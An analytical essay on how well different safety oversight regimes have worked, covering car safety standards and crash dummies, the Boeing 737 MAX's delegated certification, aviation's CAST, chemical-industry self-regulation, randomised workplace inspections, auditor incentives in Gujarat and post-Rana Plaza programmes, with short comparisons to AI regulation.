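Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers who are better protected have less to fear from a crash, so they drive faster or less carefully. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the regulations, compared it with the actual rate, and found no net benefit. Crashes had become less deadly for the people in the car, but there were more of them, and more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died.

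Occupant deaths equal the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of an occupant dying in each. If a seat belt cuts that chance by 20 per cent, crashes have to rise by 25 per cent to cancel the gain, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If crashes rise by only 5 per cent, occupant deaths still fall by 16 per cent. But the belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if crashes involving them also rise by 5 per cent, their deaths rise by the same proportion. Even a weak response by drivers would therefore shift some of the harm from car buyers to pedestrians.

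Three replies to Peltzman disputed how much riskier driving offset the benefits of safety standards. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejected his assumptions, model and data, and concluded from evidence he had left out that the standards did reduce deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some additional risk-taking in year-by-year data, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

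Peltzman has since conceded much of the empirical point. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, he calls the original work "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says his critics accept it too and dispute only how strong the response is in particular cases. This seems fair. The later studies make a complete offset unlikely for the early car standards, but Crandall and Graham found a partial one, and its size could easily differ for another product.

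Pedestrians are the people most exposed to such an effect. Better brakes protect them as well as drivers, and NHTSA counts the pedestrians saved. But until 2026, the agency had released no results on how well particular models protect a pedestrian they hit. *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced the first, which covered 102 models for 2027 from ten manufacturers.

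### Women and the male crash dummy

Vallor and Luger cited crash-test dummies modelled on the average man as an example of what happens when engineers decide alone. But manufacturers and the regulator both had a part in choosing the male dummy, so the example is a weaker argument for binding oversight than it would be if the manufacturers had chosen it over the regulator's objection.

General Motors designed an influential family of crash-test dummies in the 1970s, and NHTSA wrote the first dummy into federal regulations in the same decade. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) says that early work centred on a midsize man, a design engineers then scaled down to a small woman and up to a large man. EcoloAuto's *Techno décryptée — THOR-05F* traces the current small female dummy to the General Motors family and describes it as a shrunken man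 with a chest added. Industry and the regulator still share the work. In 2025, NHTSA revised the small female dummy's chest jacket and spine in response to a petition from a manufacturers' association, according to its *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy, Incorporation by Reference* (2025).

There is direct evidence that a dummy of one sex can't substitute for a dummy of the other. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) reports tests in which dummies of an average woman and an average man were struck from behind at 16 km/h in two car seats, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. In real crashes, the two seats had shown different patterns of neck injury for women and men. The dummies also moved noticeably differently, so one dummy's results gave little insight into the other's. Two seats are a small sample, but they link the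 laboratory result to injuries on the road. Svensson notes that both regulatory and consumer tests use the average man to represent the average adult.

It is less clear how much harm this did. According to NHTSA, women in the front seats of vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009 had an 18.3 per cent higher risk of death than men in crashes of similar severity. The difference was 6.3 per cent for model years 2010 to 2020, and 2.9 per cent for 2015 to 2020. The agency links the improvement to better restraints, such as two-stage air bags and belts that limit the load on the chest. Most of the gap therefore closed before the new female dummy entered any official test, which suggests that a poor dummy was not the only obstacle to protecting women, or that the scaled-down one was more useful than its critics allow.

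The gap between women and men is larger for injuries. In a 2026 study, NHTSA reported that women had a 46 per cent higher risk than men of at least moderate injury in frontal crashes, and a 128 per cent higher risk for the foot and ankle. These figures come from models that estimate odds, which exaggerate a difference in risk when an injury is common. The agency found a statistically significant disadvantage for women in only 26 per cent of its 150 models, mostly for moderate injuries. In frontal crashes, most of the differences in serious head, chest and abdominal injuries were not significant.

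According to a much-quoted University of Virginia figure, women wearing seat belts are 73 per cent more likely than men to be seriously injured in a frontal crash. The figure appears in *A Crash Test Dummy Built for Women Wins Top Global Innovation Award* (2026), a press release from Humanetics, which makes the new dummy. It is hard to reconcile with the non-significant result without knowing how much the vehicles and crashes differed, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that men and women face the same risk. The evidence for a gap is strongest for leg, foot and ankle injuries.

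The new dummy, THOR-05F, has about 150 sensors, and its shape and response are based on women's bodies. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the first three prototypes to 2015–2018. Tests in the rear seat then damaged the chest and broke sensors, which led to a redesign and more trials. NHTSA released the specifications in November 2025, so manufacturers can now buy and test with the dummy. But the criteria for translating its readings into injury risks are unfinished, and a final rule is needed before it can be used in compliance tests. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gives 2027 or 2028 as the earliest expected date for its use in new-car safety tests. A companion dummy for side impacts is further behind because its chest did not behave enough like a woman's and engineers have had to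 redesign it twice.

Even THOR-05F represents a very small woman, at about 151 cm and 49 kg. Swedish researcher Astrid Linder, whose team built a dummy of the average woman, objects that THOR-05F does not represent women in general. EcoloAuto reports that Volvo has used female dummies in crash tests since 1995. If that is right, at least one manufacturer acted on the problem long before the American regulator finished its own solution.

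The regulator therefore made the same omission as the manufacturers, so the example does little to support the view that a binding overseer will correct narrow engineering. A binding rule may even have made the omission worse, since a company that must pass a test with one kind of body has good reason to design for that body. The example fits Vallor and Luger's argument about breadth better. Someone with a stake in women's safety and a real say in the specification might have questioned the dummy in the 1970s, although including women would not by itself have produced the missing data on how their bodies respond in a crash.

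NHTSA's public crash databases did help to expose the problem, because researchers could use them to compare women with men across many manufacturers, which no single company's tests could do. A House committee then noted that NHTSA had been working on advanced dummies for almost fifteen years, called its planned update of the new-car tests long overdue, and directed the agency to report publicly on its progress.

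### Cars and AI

Car regulation most resembles AI regulation in how it divides work between companies and the regulator. Car manufacturers know their products better than NHTSA does, test them themselves and release them without permission, while the agency sets requirements and can act afterwards. The European Union has similar powers over general-purpose AI models. The car record suggests that this arrangement can prevent a great deal of harm without licensing, provided that the standard is demanding and someone outside the company collects the data. It also shows that such a regulator can gradually come to require only what the industry already does. An AI regulator that turned the leading laboratories' existing safety policies into law would bring careless companies up to that level but add little at those laboratories.

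Peltzman's mechanism could also apply to AI. A doctor who knows that a diagnostic system has passed an official test may check its answers less often. The car studies can't show how large this effect would be, because it depends on how users of that system respond.

The comparison between cars and AI is weakest on testing. Any laboratory can repeat a frontal crash at a given speed, and NHTSA analysed more than 570 tests to confirm that different copies of the THOR-05F crash-test dummy give consistent readings. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of failures to test for, because people use it for purposes its developer never considered. Performance standards are more plausible for AI systems with one job, such as reading X-rays or driving a car.

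Cars also change more slowly than AI models and stay in use for a long time, so a car standard can take years to write and still be useful. An AI test that took as long to develop as THOR-05F would arrive many generations of frontier models too late. However, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct it for every user in a day, whereas a car recall depends on owners bringing in their vehicles. This advantage disappears if the developer has published the model's weights, because it can't take back the copies.

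Car regulators also had the advantage of plentiful data. Tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year, in crashes similar enough for researchers to measure the effect of a single component. Some AI harms, such as wrong medical advice or unfair rejections of job applicants, may be frequent and similar enough to study in the same way. Regulators would have no such series of cases to learn from before a rare failure that injured a very large number of people at once.

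## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

American car makers can sell a new model without NHTSA's approval, but aircraft makers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before an airliner may carry passengers. The FAA can therefore keep an unsafe design out of service. But Boeing employees do much of the FAA's checking, an arrangement called delegated oversight. They did so for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

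### Who does the checking

The two main certificates an airliner needs are a type certificate, which approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer writes plans setting out which rules apply and how it will show that it meets them. It then runs tests and analyses, and an FAA official or a delegate decides whether the results satisfy each rule. The FAA chooses which of these decisions to delegate.

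The present system dates from the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), a rule that let more companies do work for the agency and widened the range of tasks they could do. Boeing joined in 2009. According to AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*, company inspectors already did much of this work, but the FAA appointed them. Under the new system, Boeing selects the people and organises them into a unit that represents the FAA inside the company. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the company to have a manual describing how it appoints and trains the unit's members, audits the unit and communicates with the FAA.

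The members remain Boeing employees, and a Boeing vice-president ran the unit while the FAA was certifying the MAX. A member with a question for the FAA first had to try to settle it within the unit. Members could contact the FAA directly only about technical points on an already documented FAA method, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. These details come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the second crash, with specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

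The review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that supervised it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some of them may have been new to the job. The office had to decide the matters the FAA had kept for itself and audit Boeing's unit, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight.

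The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents what Boeing's staff knew about this danger and what they told others.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that anyone at Boeing shared the result |
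| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training, and a unit member agrees | No evidence that the unit member passed this on |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS that also works at low speed | Hours later, officials who do not know of the change agree to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a unit member raises concerns about faulty sensor data, which colleagues discount | The unit member does not report the concerns |
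| August 2017 | Boeing learns that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft, and a unit member agrees to leave the repair until 2020 | The unit member does not report the fault |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. At least four unit members knew that Boeing's own test pilot had taken more than ten seconds. Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to share the documents that recorded this, and the committee accepted that withholding such information did not always break a rule.

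Boeing also had a large financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200m and nearly $400m. A unit member who told the FAA that pilots might struggle with MCAS would have risked costing their own employer that money. In a 2016 Boeing survey of unit members, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

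The joint review explains how the FAA's procedures failed to catch the problem. The agency at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing. Boeing did not update its safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speeds the critical case. It also spread the description of MCAS over several documents, and FAA engineers couldn't tell from them which sensors the software used or how far it could move the tail. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This expert judgement assumes that the FAA's small and partly inexperienced staff would have noticed what Boeing's engineers had dismissed.

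### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised that the crew could cut power to the motor MCAS was using. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

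The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive telling pilots which procedure to follow, and let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

Delegation explains the first crash better than the second. By March 2019 the FAA knew about MCAS and could have grounded the aircraft on its own authority. It had also made some earlier decisions itself, such as letting Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system because of the expense. Having more FAA engineers read Boeing's documents would not have changed that decision, which FAA managers made for commercial reasons.

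The House committee attributed such decisions to regulatory capture. It found cases in which FAA managers overruled their specialists at Boeing's request, including one about lightning protection on the Boeing 787. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". But the joint review, which included FAA staff, also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS. The two inquiries differ more on the remedy, since the committee thought the FAA had delegated too much, while the review held that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved.

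### The defence of delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work because the manufacturer employs many of the people who understand its aircraft. If the FAA had to do the work of Boeing's 1,500 unit members itself, it would have to compete for engineers with Boeing and its rivals, or certify new aircraft more slowly. The delay would harm safety if the new aircraft were safer than the ones they replaced.

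Defenders can also point to the safety record. The ScienceBlog article *Airline safety continues to improve new MIT study shows* reports Arnold Barnett's estimate that air travel worldwide caused one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a fall of about 97 per cent, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

This shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation made flying safe, since the fall began decades before the 2005 rule and also reflects better aircraft, training and air traffic control. American figures are a particularly poor test of the FAA's certification work. According to *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), US-owned airlines had 0.65 deaths per 100 million people on board in the 2019 fiscal year, far below the official target of 5.9. Both MAX crashes happened that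 year, but the figure excludes them because the airlines were foreign.

### Reform, and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency approval over the engineers a company chooses for its certification unit, and forbids managers from interfering with their work. These provisions address the withholding of information and the pressure on engineers that the inquiries had found, but Boeing still employs the unit's members.

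The Act also brought in a wider range of people. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* describes an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture that included labour unions, airlines, other manufacturers, NASA and independent engineers. The panel could only review and make recommendations. The FAA appointed it in January 2023, two years after the Act became law, and it reported in February 2024.

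A month before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. This was a failure of production, whereas MCAS had been a failure of design. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so the FAA itself had certified this aircraft. An independent official at the end of the production line is unlikely to find a fault that workers have already covered with the cabin wall.

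The FAA never closed Boeing's unit. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) reports that the FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025, after considering factors that included whether Boeing had adopted policies against interfering with unit members. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) announced that inspections had produced comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

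Alternating weeks allow a much better comparison than most in this field, because both parties certified similar aircraft from the same factories over the same months. However, Boeing knew that its authority depended on the outcome, so its staff had good reason to be unusually careful. The FAA's announcement gives no figures, and similar numbers of recorded faults would not prove that both parties had looked equally hard. The trial also did not test delegated design approval, where the MCAS failures occurred. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits and spend more of its inspectors' time on earlier stages of production, where they would probably have had the best chance of finding the missing bolts.

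Penalties for breaking the rules have been small for a company of Boeing's size. Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees* reports that the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25m for allegedly pressuring unit members at a 787 factory in South Carolina. The discount clause in the Southwest contract put at least 160 times as much at stake.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

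American aviation also has a voluntary oversight body with a much broader membership, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Founded in 1997, it brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines, professional unions and research groups. It aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent by 2007. According to CAST's slides on the website of the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, its members make voluntary commitments and decide by consensus. They analyse accident data, agree on the main problems and possible remedies, set priorities, and build the chosen measures into their own work.

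The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) ranks types of accident by how deadly they are as well as how common. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. A simple count would give a harmless scrape on the runway the same weight as a crash with no survivors. The 65 accidents in the ranking add up to 13.9, which means that an average accident killed about a fifth of the people on board. Failures of systems other than the engines, loss of control in flight and flying into the ground rank highest.

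CAST's best-known result is an 83 per cent fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes this to the measures that CAST's members adopted, but NHTSA (2016) credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". NHTSA's account is more believable. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half in each decade for fifty years. At that rate, half the original risk would have remained in the United States after ten years, but only 17 per cent did.

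Part of that difference may be chance. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a few crashes can change the rate a great deal, and CAST began just after 1996, an unusually bad year in which the crashes of ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 killed 340 people. There is also no comparable group of American airlines that stayed out of CAST. CAST may well have saved many lives by directing effort towards the deadliest problems, but the 83 per cent figure can't show how many.

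### Powers, independence and membership

The FAA had binding powers over the MAX, but it relied on Boeing's employees to tell it about the dangers that would require using them. Its managers' closeness to Boeing also weakened its oversight, even when the agency's own specialists objected. The same problems could affect evaluators working inside AI laboratories if the laboratory chooses them or controls what they may report.

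CAST had a broad membership and no power to compel anyone. This seems to have worked because its members wanted much the same thing. After a crash, airlines lose customers and manufacturers lose orders, and pilots die in crashes too. The accidents CAST studied had also been publicly investigated, so members could see the problems without anyone having to disclose a secret. MCAS was a much harder case for such a body, because there was no accident to study before October 2018 and Boeing, which held the evidence, stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by sharing it. Only a regulator could have made Boeing hand over its simulator results.

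## Factories: measured effects of self-regulation, inspections, audits and worker committees

The evidence on factories is better than the evidence on cars and aircraft, most of which comes from comparing one period with another. Some regulators have used a lottery to decide which workplaces to inspect, and others have let researchers change the rules for a random half of the plants they oversee. If chance alone decides which factories get stricter oversight, a later difference between the two groups is probably due to that oversight. Self-regulation is harder to study because companies choose whether to join.

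### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and the public blamed the whole industry, not only the companies with bad records. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution, transporting chemicals and preparing for emergencies.

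The codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a member could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

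Such a programme could still work, because the association held thousands of meetings a year where the best companies could pass on their methods and embarrass the worst. But a company could also join for its reputation and then do very little.

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemicals that American factories emit. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test depends on the few companies that joined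 or left after 1990. They found no sign in either analysis that membership helped.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported a large reduction even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing to it. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to them.

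King and Lenox think that some companies used membership as insurance. A member accused of causing damage could say it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones once both had signed the same codes. The association also had a weak motive to make its members cut emissions. Overfishing reduces fishermen's future catch, but emissions hurt a chemical company mainly through its reputation, which a trade association can protect with publicity instead of cleaner factories.

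The American nuclear industry's safety institute seems to have done better at regulating its members. A government regulator backed it, and it twice passed its assessments of a member to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Andrew King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

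The 2000 study would make the programme look worse than it was if the companies that joined were mostly ones that found pollution unusually hard to cut. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The method gives the wrong answer if Dow also sends the cleaner technology to Louisiana, but their statistical checks did not reveal such a problem.

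An early draft of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that Responsible Care had no significant average effect on air pollution per employee. The plausible range ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, and only about 1 per cent of participating plants showed a significant reduction. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, a difference equal to about four years of the industry's average decline. The size of the estimated effect depends a good deal on the sample and method, but neither version supports the claim that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

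The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents, or about 15 per cent on the same base. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution makes a company more likely to join but does not affect accidents in any other way. This may not hold, because a company that rebuilds a plant to reduce its emissions may also make it safer.

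If members did prevent accidents without cutting pollution, incentives may explain the difference. An explosion damages the company's plant, injures its staff and gets into the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Self-regulation would then work better against harm to the company itself than against harm to outsiders, where the case for outside oversight is strongest.

The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that the requirement had no significant average effect on accidents. Adding third-party certification to a voluntary programme therefore does not necessarily make it more effective.

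### Inspections chosen by lottery

Inspectors usually go where people have recently been hurt, which distorts comparisons between inspected workplaces and others. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries. Its inspectors enforce legal standards and can impose penalties, so these inspections were binding oversight by a single government body.

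Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms that Cal/OSHA could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide. Converted from logarithms into percentages, they run from about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and about 8 to 40 per cent for costs.

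The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, instead of the logs that employers keep for inspectors. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspectors often order firms to keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them heavily for poor records. Compensation claims avoid this problem because an inspection does not change a firm's reasons for recording them.

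The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment. Employment grew 2.7 per cent more at the inspected firms, payroll 0.5 per cent more and sales 0.2 per cent more, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For employment, the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.5 per cent. For sales, it runs from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so a substantial loss remains possible. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others.

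Levine very roughly estimated that one inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, for firms with an average of 34 workers. This assumes that all injury costs fell by 26 per cent, as compensation costs did. If they fell only as much as the number of injuries did, the saving would be about $83,000. Either figure is many times the roughly $3,400 that the government spent per inspection in a similar federal programme, though this cost excludes whatever employers spent on repairs.

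The US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. Cal/OSHA randomly selected the firms it inspected, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to assemble their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to carry out each visit. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes serious bias less likely.

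A federal programme that used a lottery to select workplaces with unusually high injury rates for inspection provides a cleaner test, because researchers could compare selected workplaces with unselected ones. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The selected workplaces had 3 per cent fewer injuries requiring time off work in the year of selection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The true effect of an inspection is probably larger than 3 per cent, since inspectors never visited about a fifth of the selected workplaces and did visit 24 per cent of the unselected ones within the next three years.

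Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the same programme to estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. This was a 9 per cent reduction, almost the same as in California. They calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit.

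None of these studies measures the effect of having safety laws, because the uninspected firms had to obey the same laws. They also leave out any improvement at firms that removed a hazard because an inspector might come. The total effect of inspections may therefore be larger than the effect of the visits themselves.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

Governments often save money by replacing their own inspectors with private auditors that companies hire. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to hire auditors since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution board. The board could withdraw the licence of an auditor who cheated, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

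*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. The researchers and the pollution board ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly assigned about half of them to a new four-part system.

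1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

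Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured emissions at some of the plants that had stayed under the old system, so the auditors' reports could be compared with actual emissions. The table gives the results for airborne particles, which are dangerous to breathe. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows how many readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit, the range where a dishonest auditor would be likely to put a false figure.

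| Share of particle readings just below the limit | In the auditors' reports | In the re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the re-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

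Six months after the last audits, average emissions at the plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They risked the most from an honest report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

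Since the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because with only a higher fee an auditor could keep the money and still take a bribe, and with only re-checks a plant could still hire the most lenient auditor. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reports further in the second year. About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find new ways to collude.

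The extra fee was modest, at about 21,000 rupees ($420) per plant each year, though the re-checks were an additional cost. An AI company that selects and pays its own evaluators creates the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's plants did, even if its evaluators are more scrupulous.

A second experiment, run at the same time, suggests that the number of checks mattered less than their quality. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists reported that doubling the rate of government inspections at Gujarat's plants improved compliance only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the extra visits, which went to plants chosen at random, than on visits to plants that officials had chosen using their own judgement. A regulator with good local knowledge may therefore prevent more harm by choosing which plants to inspect.

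### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, the eight-storey Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before, and managers had ordered staff back to work. Clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh already sent auditors to many of their suppliers, but those audits usually covered working hours, wages and fire exits, not structural safety.

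Two programmes followed within months. More than 200 companies, mainly European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair. The companies had to stop buying from factories that refused repairs and help make the repairs affordable, and the unions could take a company that broke its promises to binding arbitration. The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016 and settled both cases, one for more than $2m.

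North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead of joining the Accord. Its members, fewer than 30 companies, governed it, and unions were not parties to the agreement. Like the Accord, the Alliance published inspection findings and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs, so it was not purely voluntary for the factories. The clearest difference was that workers' representatives had no vote in the Alliance and no legal claim against the brands.

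By the end of 2018, both programmes reported that factories had completed about 90 per cent of the repairs inspectors first requested. Unions and binding arbitration may still have made a difference that these figures do not show. Each programme counted its own repairs, and a missing fire door and a weak column may each count as one item, although they threaten very different numbers of people. Brands also chose which programme to join, and the two groups bought from partly different factories. Several hundred factories supplied both groups, so either programme or both might have prompted their repairs. Building collapses are too rare to compare the programmes by deaths.

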